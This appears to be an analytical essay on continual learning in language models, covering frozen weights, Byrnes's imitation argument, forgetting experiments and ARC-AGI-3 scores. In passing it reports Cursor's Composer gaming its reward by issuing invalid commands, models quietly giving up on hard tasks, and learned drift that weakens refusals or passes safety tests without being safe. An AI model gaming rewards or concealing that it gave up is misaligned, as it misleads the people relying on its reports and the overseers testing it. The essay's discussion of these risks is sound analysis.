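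### Did researchers study the wrong problems?

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Researchers mostly trained small networks on many separate tasks and tried to stop the tasks from interfering with each other. Lampinen thinks this interference is less serious than it looked. A network that seems to have forgotten a task often still holds most of the relevant information, and retraining only its last layer can recover the ability. He adds that interference is weaker in large pretrained models.

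His best evidence is that companies train language models in stages that use very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one.

This is convincing about interference when a developer controls the training. The developer can choose the order of the material, mix in old data and discard a version that turns out badly. If a model learned from its users, the developer would have much less control over what data it received and when.

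*Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) also criticises the field's choice of problems, objecting that researchers have mainly tested whether a network can learn new categories without forgetting old ones. Older rules could be strict too. NeurIPS's *Continual Learning* workshop page required a system of fixed size with no direct access to past tasks, though it could remember a limited amount, so an office worker with a growing archive of emails would not meet either requirement.

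Lampinen thinks the main unsolved problem is positive transfer, in which learning one thing makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better afterwards. Lampinen sees no general method yet for carrying over what a language model learns in its context window.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures both transfer and forgetting. For a sequence of *K* tasks, let *R*ᵢ,ⱼ be the score on task *j* after training on the first *i* tasks, with *i* = 0 for the untouched model. Then

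backward transfer = average of (*R*_K,ₖ − *R*ₖ,ₖ) over tasks 1 to *K* − 1

forward transfer = average of (*R*ₖ₋₁,ₖ − *R*₀,ₖ) over tasks 2 to *K*

Suppose a model learns to answer complaints and then to process refunds. It scores 80 percent on complaints just after learning them but 70 percent after also learning refunds, so its backward transfer is −10 points. It scores 30 percent on refunds at the start and 45 percent after learning only complaints, so its forward transfer is +15 points. A model with frozen weights and no memory scores zero on both measures because it never learns anything and so has nothing to forget.

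### How current systems keep what they learn

AI products already use several forms of persistence, and they differ in what they keep and for whom.

| Form | What persists | Who benefits | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The full text of the work so far | One user or project | Everything, when the session ends |
| Notes and memory files | Whatever a person or model wrote down | The user or team on that project | Whatever nobody wrote down |
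| Retrieval | Stored documents and records | Anyone with access to the store | Anything the search misses |
| Retraining by the developer | Patterns common to many users | All users | Most of what is particular to one user |
| Weight changes for one job | An adjustment to the model for that job | One customer | Lessons for everyone else, and possibly some old abilities |

In Lampinen's example, someone who has written a paper with a language model and wants help with a follow-up has to put the first paper into the context window. A longer window lets the user include more of the earlier work, but a job that produced 40,000 tokens of reading and thinking a day would fill a one-million-token window in 25 days.

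Claude Code relies on notes to carry information between sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session starts with an empty context window, and the program then loads two kinds of notes into it. People write CLAUDE.md files to record things such as a team's coding standards. Claude writes its own notes when a user corrects it or it discovers something useful, such as the command that builds the project. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's own notes load automatically. Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably.

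With retrieval, the system searches a larger store and adds only the relevant parts to the context. An agent might record its user's favourite colour in a database and look it up months later. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that such stores get worse as they grow, because useful entries are crowded out by outdated and low-quality ones, and recommends removing some of the latter.

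Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on data from users' sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from these sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. This can also teach the model unwanted behavior. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed the problem by counting those examples as failures.

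A customer can also change a model's weights for one job with a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, which Google offers through its Vertex AI service. For example, instead of retraining a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of weights, which contains 16 million numbers, the customer might train two thin grids, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, whose product is added to the original. Together they contain 64,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model. Someone usually has to choose the training examples and run the training, so the model isn't yet learning by itself as it works.

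### Three hard cases

A person with severe amnesia who keeps a diary can write down that a client hates jargon and read it the next day, so she and her diary together learn in the weak sense. She is not a very effective learner, because reading the diary takes more of each morning as it grows, whereas a language model can read the same diary in seconds.

But she may have an advantage over the model in another way. In the 1960s, the psychologist Brenda Milner had the amnesic patient Henry Molaison trace a star while looking at his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he didn't remember having done it before. Practice was still changing his brain, whereas a model with frozen weights can benefit from practice only through what goes into its context or notes.

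Suppose a model reads notes every morning that make it as good at the job as months of experience would. It passes the six-month test, and an employer would have no reason to care that its weights were frozen. But it is uncertain whether anyone could write such notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent called Eko that learns by writing notes to itself and loses a skill when the technique is deleted from them, so some skills can be stored as text. Patel's example of students learning the saxophone is meant to show that others can't. How much of ordinary office work is like playing the saxophone is an empirical question, so a definition of continual learning can't answer it.

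The last case is a company that retrains its model every month on all its users' work. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this improves the model's general knowledge of the world but not its knowledge of the current state of a particular job, which exists only in its context. That seems right. After a year, the model might be a much better video editor and still not know what Patel liked about last week's clips.

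Monthly retraining falls short because it mostly teaches the model what users have in common, as does Cursor's much faster five-hour cycle. If the company kept the monthly schedule but retrained a separate copy for each client, each copy might pass the six-month test, though it would learn in jumps. People may also learn somewhat like this, if Karpathy is right that they transfer part of each day's experience into longer-term memory during sleep.

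### By degrees, or only by changing weights

Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually rather than be solved all at once. He compares it to in-context learning, which researchers were still improving five years after GPT-3. He expects one company to make initial progress and the others to copy it soon after. He also suspects that learning from use will have diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies of an AI consultant would each learn a lot on the job, but the millionth might learn little that the others hadn't.

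On this view, the question is how effectively AI now learns, and people can disagree about how effective is enough. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* takes a similar position. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a small survey that used almost the same definition of an effective learner. Five of the seven respondents thought it less than 50 percent likely that agents that met this definition would be widespread within three years.

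Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, defines "real" continual learning much more strictly. His example is AlphaZero, the game-playing program that started with random weights and became an expert by playing against itself. In his view, a real continual learner permanently changes its own weights, can build new knowledge on old without any obvious limit, and can work out things nobody has shown it. He thinks longer context windows and better notes address the problem of losing track of information, not that of building new knowledge.

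When a reader asked whether the agent with the favourite-colour database would count, Byrnes said it was definitely not "real" continual learning, though he didn't mind what anyone else called it. Another reader suggested a method from the company Sakana AI, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA adapter from it. Byrnes said this didn't qualify either. For him, then, a change of weights is necessary but not sufficient.

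*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, November 2026) shows why this extra condition is sensible. In the study, a language model was given a damaged version of itself and repaired it by adjusting its own weights. The result is striking, but repairing damage is different from learning a new job.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) also reserves the term for weight changes, for a practical reason. A stored document that turns out to be harmful can be deleted, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A model whose weights change during use may also no longer be the one that safety testers examined. A regulator therefore has good reason to care where the learning is stored, though an employer would care more about the results.

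*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) puts the learning in an external memory and leaves the model unchanged. *Position* (2026), which argues for modular memory, would combine the approaches by having a system learn quickly through its context and memory, then slowly move the most useful knowledge into its weights.

The choice of definition can settle in advance whether continual learning will follow the pattern of earlier barriers.

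| What counts as continual learning | Status in December 2026 | What this means for the optimists' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anything persists from use | Achieved, with notes and stored memories | It succeeds, but trivially |
| The developer updates the weights with data from use | Achieved, for example by Cursor | It succeeds, through engineering more than scale |
| Fast, broad and lasting improvement, by any method | Partly achieved | Evidence can decide |
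| Each deployed model keeps changing its own weights as it works | Not in wide use | Scaling alone cannot be enough |

The last row follows from the definitions. Scaling leaves the method unchanged, and frozen weights are part of the current method. If only weight changes count as continual learning, a larger model with frozen weights can never qualify, even if it edits Patel's videos better than his human editors do. A sceptic who uses this definition is right about scaling by definition. An optimist who counts anything that persists can claim success just as easily, because a saved text file would qualify.

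## Whether frozen weights make continual learning different in kind

If continual learning by definition requires a model to change its own weights, a model with frozen weights can't do it at any size. A more substantial claim is that frozen weights would limit how well a model could do its job. That claim is the best reason to doubt that continual learning resembles the barriers that fell to scaling.

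A model's output is a function *f*(*θ*, *c*) of its weights *θ* and the contents of its context window *c*. The disputes about common sense and reasoning were about whether any set of weights would produce good answers, and developers found such weights with larger networks and better training. Continual learning happens after training has ended. If a person spent six months learning a job, that would correspond to a series of weights *θ*₁, *θ*₂, *θ*₃, ..., each better suited to the job than the last. A deployed model keeps the same *θ*, and only *c* changes. A larger network has more weights, but they are still frozen, so scaling can help only if a growing *c* can substitute for changes to *θ*.

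### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model with frozen weights can't learn to imitate continual learning. His main example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random weights that its training code keeps changing as it plays. Suppose a developer records a million steps of this process, trains a transformer to predict the program's next move, and then freezes the transformer. Byrnes thinks the transformer could imitate the play it had seen. But if the original program trained for another ten million steps, it might discover new strategies, and he doesn't think the frozen transformer would.

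His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A learning program improves because a rule changes its weights, and each change builds on earlier ones.
2. Training a transformer to imitate the program changes the transformer's weights, but only until the developer freezes them.
3. To keep learning as the program does, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of further weight changes through its internal activity alone.
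4. A transformer can carry out only some kinds of computation, and training is very unlikely to produce one that contains a whole second learning program.
5. So the only practical way to find out what millions of updates would produce is to run them.

Anyone who does run them is using a learning algorithm that changes weights, and is no longer relying on imitation. Byrnes's claim is about what real transformers can do. He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could succeed, because it could consider every possible program, including the one it was imitating.

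He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a field nobody has written about. He imagines sealing Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" off from the world for 100 years. He thinks human geniuses would emerge with whole new sciences but language models with frozen weights would not, however long their context windows. He allows that future models might match what the humans could do in one minute, since people can't build many new concepts that quickly either.

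Byrnes asks readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or could never scale to superintelligence. His argument also doesn't cover a model that its developer keeps training after release. If a system gathered its own experience and ran gradient descent on it in a loop, he would call that a real continual learning algorithm. (Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.) He doubts that a closed group of language models could get useful new concepts into their weights this way, but treats that as a separate question. He expects someone to invent real continual learning sooner or later.

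### Textbooks in the context window

Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training data, including every use of vectors and matrices, and then puts linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context window. Byrnes predicts that the model would do very badly with the new material. He thinks a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights, put there by many training examples of people using them correctly.

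Linear algebra is a good example because its concepts build on each other. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches without changing its direction, so someone who has to look up "vector" and "matrix" each time will struggle with "eigenvector" and find later chapters even harder. Students avoid this by doing exercises until the early ideas become automatic. Byrnes makes the same point with Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who has 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. A laser safety manual would be useless to Grog until he had spent years learning what a laser is.

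A real experiment comes fairly close to this. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which should therefore know nothing about digital computers. They showed models of this kind a few example Python functions, then asked for new ones, allowing 100 tries at each problem. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

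Otherwise identical models trained on the modern web, which contains a lot of code, did far better. This fits Byrnes's prediction, but the test put the old-fashioned models at a disadvantage. They were small by 2026 standards, had a few examples but no textbook to learn from, and were trained on text full of scanning errors. In separate tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw machine-scanned text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and that automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. The programming scores rose slowly but steadily with scale, as an optimist would expect. A better test would remove one field from a leading model's training data and then supply the textbooks, but training such a model just for this would be very expensive.

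Other evidence suggests that models have trouble combining many new pieces of information. Petty et al. (2026) report that models working from material in the context window sometimes give up on hard tasks without making this obvious, which they call "quiet quitting". *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of experiments that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the observations.

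### What a frozen network can imitate

Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed how a frozen network could do this.

Suppose the task is to find a rule of the form *y* = *wx* from two examples. When *x* is 1, *y* is 2, and when *x* is 2, *y* is 4. The right value of *w* is 2, but the learner starts with *w* = 0. One step of gradient descent changes *w* by

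Δ*w* = −*η* × average of (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)*xᵢ*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Since *w* is 0 at first, this is just *η* times the average of *xᵢyᵢ*. The products are 2 and 8, which average 5, so if *η* is 0.2 the step raises *w* to 1. For a new input of 3, the learner now predicts 3. Two steps give 4.5, three give 5.25, and more steps bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 6.

A network can calculate the prediction from the first step without storing a new *w* anywhere. The prediction for a new input *x* is

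Δ*w* × *x* = *η* × average of *yᵢ*(*xᵢx*)

To calculate the right-hand side, the network multiplies the new input by each example's input, uses the result to weight that example's answer, and averages. Here the two terms are 6 and 24, so the average is 15, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 3 again. Attention layers, the parts of a transformer that let one token draw on others, are well suited to this kind of calculation. Their weights stay the same, and the "learning" appears only in the activity they produce. Each additional layer can take another step.

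The researchers then trained small transformers on many random problems of this kind to see whether the networks would find the method themselves. With one layer, the network's predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent, even on larger inputs than it had seen in training. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps and closely matched an improved version of gradient descent. Most of these networks used a simplified form of attention, and von Oswald and colleagues say their findings are limited to small transformers and simple problems. They expect the mechanism to explain only part of in-context learning in larger models.

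They also make the comparison with training only the last layer of a network. For more complicated curves, an earlier part of the transformer turns each input into useful features, and a later part imitates gradient descent to find how to combine them. The features come from ordinary training and stay fixed. This resembles Byrnes's distinction between combining existing concepts in new ways and forming new concepts.

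### The replies to Byrnes

One reader of Byrnes's post thought the argument would be stronger if it were based on the transformer's structure instead of on imitation. A transformer processes the tokens in its context in parallel, so within a single pass, a calculation can build on another only in a later layer. The number of gradient steps it can imitate in one pass is therefore at most roughly proportional to its number of layers, however long the context is. A model with 100 layers might imitate about 100 steps, whereas the Breakout program takes millions.

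Written reasoning loosens this limit. If a model works something out in layer 60, later tokens can use the result only from layer 61 upwards. If the model writes the result down, the result enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can build on it. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to a million layers of calculation in sequence.

But the written text holds far less information than the weights. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 130,000, a token holds at most 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens hold at most about 21 kilobytes. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Byrnes says in a footnote that replacing one pass with 10,000 passes of written reasoning doesn't change his argument. The extra passes make the number of steps much less of a problem, but it is still hard to see how a model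 could write down all the small changes that practice makes to a network's weights.

A transformer could instead keep some of this information in the activity it stores for every token it reads. This activity can have the same effect as a change of weights. If a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 2, an input of 3 gives 6. If the context raises the input to 4, the output is 8, the same as if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had risen to 2⅔. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for the layers of a transformer.

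The record can also store a lot. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it takes up 320 kilobytes per token, and at that rate it would use more memory than the weights after roughly 430,000 tokens. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) cite this growth as a reason context can't be enough, and argue that lasting learning has to move information into the weights. They work for Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers.

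Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a way to shrink the record. A developer uses gradient descent to train a much smaller record than the one the model produces as it reads a long document. The smaller record can be stored and reused with the same frozen model. This supports both sides. The model can use the product of training without any change to its own weights, but making that product still takes gradient descent, which Byrnes says continual learning requires.

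Readers also suggested that reward might teach a model to learn in its context. As developers train models on longer tasks, a model that picks things up early will do better later, so reinforcement learning should strengthen whatever internal activity makes this possible. A developer could extend this across sessions by having a model write notes at the end of a task and giving them to fresh copies. The reward would depend on how well the copies did on the same task, similar tasks and different ones.

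Byrnes replies that none of this is likely to produce a learning procedure that can keep going for millions of steps. He agrees that a network with a large enough changing internal state could in principle imitate another network's weights and the rule for updating them. But he has a "rather strong belief" that training would never produce such a solution in practice, and that it would be far too slow to run. He applies the same argument to models trained by reward because, he says, they too would have to contain a second learning program.

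Several papers claim to have trained transformers that do reinforcement learning in their context window, but Byrnes is not convinced. If you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat the last enemy in a video game, you may be able to do it in two, but that might be because you saw how to win, not because watching made you a better learner. He proposed training the student on a recording that stops before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the student goes on to beat the best play it saw. One reader offered a graph as evidence that a student had done so, but later agreed that he had misread it. Another reported training a small network on 50 steps of a simple gambling problem and finding that it kept learning for 100 steps, but the network was not a transformer, and 100 steps is far short of a million.

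It remains unclear how much learning a job takes. One reader pointed out that ten years earlier, the same argument would have seemed to rule out eight-hour programming tasks, which require getting to know unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that models don't need to learn anything new for these tasks, because they have already read more code than a person could read in 100 years. This may be right, but it makes his claim harder to test, since he could say the same about any task that a frozen model can do.

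The mathematics of late 2026 is a harder case for him. The long proof of the Riemann hypothesis builds many new results on top of each other, and Claude presumably helped to write it with frozen weights. Claude had a proof-checker, a permanent record of finished results, and a mathematician to guide it. So a frozen model can contribute to a long series of new results that build on each other, if something outside the model stores and checks each one. This doesn't show that the model could have formed the concepts of a new field by itself, but it should make us less confident that context and notes are useful only for keeping track of facts.

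### Freezing as a choice

Even if Byrnes is right that a frozen model can't learn well enough, developers might stop freezing their models. They could keep training the same network with the code they already used to train it. Developers freeze the weights to avoid practical problems, and the difficulty of continual learning depends on how hard those problems are to solve.

Frozen weights keep costs down because one copy of a model can serve many customers at once. Separate copies of a 140-gigabyte model for a million customers would take up 140 petabytes. A small add-on such as a LoRA adapter, with 0.4 percent as many weights, would need only 560 megabytes per customer. Adapters also help with privacy. A shared model trained on one customer's documents might repeat them to another, and removing them later would be hard. A developer can instead keep a separate adapter for each customer and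 delete it when the customer leaves. Cost and privacy are engineering problems, and developers already have most of the tools to solve them.

Quality control is harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at Cursor's pace of one every five hours, the chance of at least one such fault is 63 percent. A procedure that is safe enough for four releases a year may therefore not be safe enough for constant learning.

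The November 2026 study of a model that rewrote its own weights shows how much such edits depend on testing. The model, which had 27 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points without using a training algorithm. Fan and colleagues report that it received its results on a reserved set of practice problems before submitting each edit, and that it withdrew the edit in five of eight sessions. In an earlier version of the experiment without this check, a smaller model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. Mathematics answers are also easy to check, but it would be much harder to write an automatic test for whether a model has become a better editor for a particular podcaster.

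Continual learning can also make a developer's safety tests out of date, even if nobody attacks the model. A note by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it learns that people who object usually have good reasons, and it refuses less often than it did when the developer tested it. Ordinary forgetting could also weaken the assistant's refusals, because they depend on the same weights as everything else it has learned.

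Testing the assistant constantly might not be enough, because if it learned from the tests, it could learn to pass them without being safe. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference talk, points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single base model that doesn't change. The Oxford note suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone has to retest it, or keeping the parts responsible for safety fixed while other parts learn, but it says that none of these proposals is fully developed.

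Of the reasons for keeping weights frozen, catastrophic forgetting looks least like a choice. A developer can resume training in an afternoon, but that does nothing to prevent the model from losing what it learned earlier.

| Reason for freezing | What could replace it | Is this a modest tweak? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost | A small adapter for each customer | Yes |
| Privacy | Separate adapters that the developer can delete | Mostly |
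| Quality control | Automatic tests before each update | For work that a computer can check |
| Safety testing | Limits on drift and repeated evaluation | Not yet |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Updates that preserve old abilities over years of use | Unknown |

The reply is right that frozen weights are not a permanent feature of neural networks, but unfreezing them isn't necessarily a small change. Adapters for particular customers would be a small change, and they might be enough for many jobs. But a single model that learns from everyone, keeps its old abilities and stays safe would need solutions that researchers don't have.

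### Whether earlier barriers also looked structural

Critics also made structural arguments about common sense and reasoning, and Gary Marcus made one of the best in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. An argument that larger networks can't solve continual learning because of how networks are built is therefore of a familiar kind, though it may sound stronger than the earlier doubts.

He considered a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. It has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and its training examples are all even numbers, such as 1010, so they all end in 0. A person who sees a few of these examples will guess that the answer always matches the input, and will answer 1111 when given 1111. The network tends to answer 1110. In training, the correct value for its last output unit was always 0, so that unit learned to give 0 for any input. The other output units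 learned to copy their digits, but they had separate weights, so what they learned did not affect the last one.

More units or more even numbers would not solve this problem. Marcus concluded that the mind must use variables, which are placeholders that can take any value, and rules that apply whatever that value is. "Output equals input" is such a rule. Networks of the kind he tested could represent it only by learning each digit separately.

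Marcus was right about those networks, but a transformer works differently. It uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying in one position is available in the others. Attention can also carry a token's content from one position to another, much as a rule with a variable would. In one experiment, von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer transformer each example's input and answer as separate tokens. The first layer apparently learned to copy them together without a programmed rule for copying, and the second then took a step of gradient descent.

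Marcus could reasonably say that the transformer's new structure supplied part of what he had asked for. An optimist could answer that its inventors wanted better translation, and that the transformer didn't need the explicit symbols and rules he had in mind. Both would be right, but neither account shows scaling alone removing a structural barrier.

The fixed amount of computation per token also limited how far a transformer could reason until people had models write out their working. GPT-3 could learn some tasks from a prompt, although before then it was natural to think that a network couldn't learn a new task unless its weights changed. Sometimes only the training needs to change. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* describes a two-layer network that completely failed to learn multiplication by standard methods. When researchers also trained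 it to predict the running sums at each step, its accuracy rose to 99 percent.

In each case, the critic correctly described a limit of a particular system, and researchers then overcame it by changing the system much less than the critic's argument suggested they would have to. These examples are selective, though, because they include only limits that researchers overcame.

Critics still make arguments of this kind. In January, Zahavy (2026) argued in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models could deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but were "structurally incapable" of the leap needed to propose them. In May, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this genuine conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. But he also said it had combined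 existing ideas from the literature, whereas Einstein made a sudden leap. In Mullainathan's own experiment that July, a model trained on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity came up with a different wrong law for each planetary system. Zahavy's claim is therefore still open, but the limitation already looks more like one of degree than it did in January.

### How much the analogy loses

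Frozen weights mainly weaken the third premise of the argument from past barriers, that continual learning is like the earlier barriers in the ways that matter. How much they weaken it depends on what an optimist is predicting.

Frozen weights are a serious objection to the prediction that scaling alone will solve continual learning. The record of past barriers suggested a 25 to 40 percent chance that scaling alone would overcome the next one, depending on which cases count. If learning well on the job requires changing weights, that chance is zero, because scaling leaves them frozen. Someone who thinks Byrnes is 50 percent likely to be right about this should therefore halve the estimate, to between about 13 and 20 percent. Frozen models' success in mathematics is a reason to put the probability that he is right below 50 percent, though their weak results with unfamiliar programming languages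 are a reason to raise it.

The probability that researchers will solve continual learning by some method should fall much less. Based on the same record, it was 50 to 80 percent, and Byrnes's argument doesn't justify halving it, because he allows that a model could learn by continuing to train after release. Forgetting and safety testing justify some reduction, particularly for a forecast of one or two years. The size of that reduction depends on whether large models keep their old abilities better than small ones when updated, which experiments can measure.

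## What experiments show about scaling and continual learning

If the argument from past barriers is right, continual learning should already be getting easier. Larger models should forget less when developers train them on something new. Frozen models should learn better from experience when they are larger, or after small changes to the software around them. Researchers have tested both predictions, and so far changes in method have helped more clearly than increases in size.

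### Forgetting and model size

In 2022, Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer trained networks on one task and then another, and measured how much performance on the first task the networks lost. Pretrained networks forgot much less than networks that started from random weights. Among the pretrained networks, larger ones forgot less, as did those pretrained on more data.

The researchers found a likely reason, which is that larger pretrained models represent different categories in ways that overlap less. Suppose the last layer of a network multiplies a list of features by a list of weights. If the network makes an error *e* on a new example with features *b*, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by *ηeb*, where *η* sets the size of the step. The network's output for an old example with features *a* then changes by

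*ηe*(*a* · *b*)

If *a* is (1, 0) and *b* is (0.8, 0.6), the old answer moves 80 percent as far as the new one. If *b* is (0, 1), the two don't overlap, and the old answer doesn't move. A larger network has more features, so it can represent unrelated things with less overlap.

A year later, Yun Luo and colleagues got the opposite result with language models. They trained models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of new tasks, then tested their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Within this range, the larger models forgot more.

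The two teams measured different things. Ramasesh's team asked whether a network kept a task it had just learned, and Luo's asked whether it kept broad abilities it already had. Larger models start with more of these abilities, and Luo and colleagues suggested that this was why they lost more. The choice of score can then decide the answer. Suppose guessing gets 25 percent on a multiple-choice test, and new training lowers a small model from 30 to 27 percent and a large one from 50 to 42. The large model has lost more points, but it has lost only 32 percent of its lead over guessing, while the small one has lost 60 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

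The length of training matters too. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that extra size has been proven to reduce forgetting in simple linear models, but that no theory covers the networks people use in practice, and that one reported benefit of size vanished when the networks trained for longer. The paper's own experiments suggest that forgetting depends on how much a network changes its internal features, as opposed to recombining the ones it has. Extra width helped when it made the network change its features less. That can also hinder continual learning, because a network that only recombines old features may not be able to learn anything very new.

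All these networks were far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Their results give optimists some reason to expect that larger models will forget less, but they don't show a trend that anyone could extend to a model that learns on the job for years.

### Forgetting and the method of training

The training method has a clearer effect. In September 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. When the two methods improved models about equally on a new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

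The researchers traced this to how far training moved a model's answers on the new task away from its original ones. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

where *q*(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y* and *p*(*y*) is the trained model's. Suppose a problem has two right answers, A and B. The original model gives A 40 percent of the time, B 10 percent, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning works with the model's own attempts, so it can simply weed out the wrong ones. That leaves A at 80 percent and B at 20, a distance of 1 bit. If a teacher's examples always use B, imitation pushes the model towards giving B every time, a distance of 3.3 bits. Both models now always answer correctly, but the second has changed much more, which puts its other abilities at greater risk.

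This finding supports the optimists' case, because developers already use reinforcement learning and it needs no new architecture. But the finding doesn't hold for every kind of experience. The July 2026 paper *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on one 8-billion-parameter model, and none was best in every case.

One test trained the model on three unrelated tasks in turn: using tools, answering finance questions, and answering biology questions. A method that rewrites the model's standing instructions raised its finance score by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. So a model can lose what it learned even when its weights never change. Only a form of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. In this method, the model's previous version acts as a teacher and keeps the new version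 close to its old answers.

The same method, self-distillation, did badly when facts changed. The researchers took four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and trained the model on 500 changed facts at a time. Self-distillation cut the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. At its best, reinforcement learning raised the score on changed facts by 6.2 points out of 100, more than any other method that altered the weights, without lowering the score on unchanged facts.

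In a third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year's reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. This time reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy on both past and future years, probably because it rewarded answers that were right by luck. Self-distillation raised accuracy on future years from near 50 percent to about 62 percent. That figure may overstate the model's skill, because a model that always predicts a rise will score well in a year when most shares go up.

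Feedback in many jobs is noisy, more like share prices than Wikipedia facts. A podcast clip, for example, can do well for reasons unrelated to its editing. Reinforcement learning may therefore preserve old abilities best in work with clear, reliable rewards, where developers could already use it. Most of the study's tests used one small model without extended reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether a larger model would handle noise better.

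### ARC-AGI-3 and learning within a session

The fastest progress has been in learning with frozen weights. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced an interactive test of the same name, made up of simple games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to try actions to learn what they do, and guess what counts as winning.

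Before the launch in March, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100 percent if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. The baseline is fairly demanding because it excludes everyone who did not complete the level.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second setup also kept the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. The table shows Astra's scores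 in both setups.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept and history compressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

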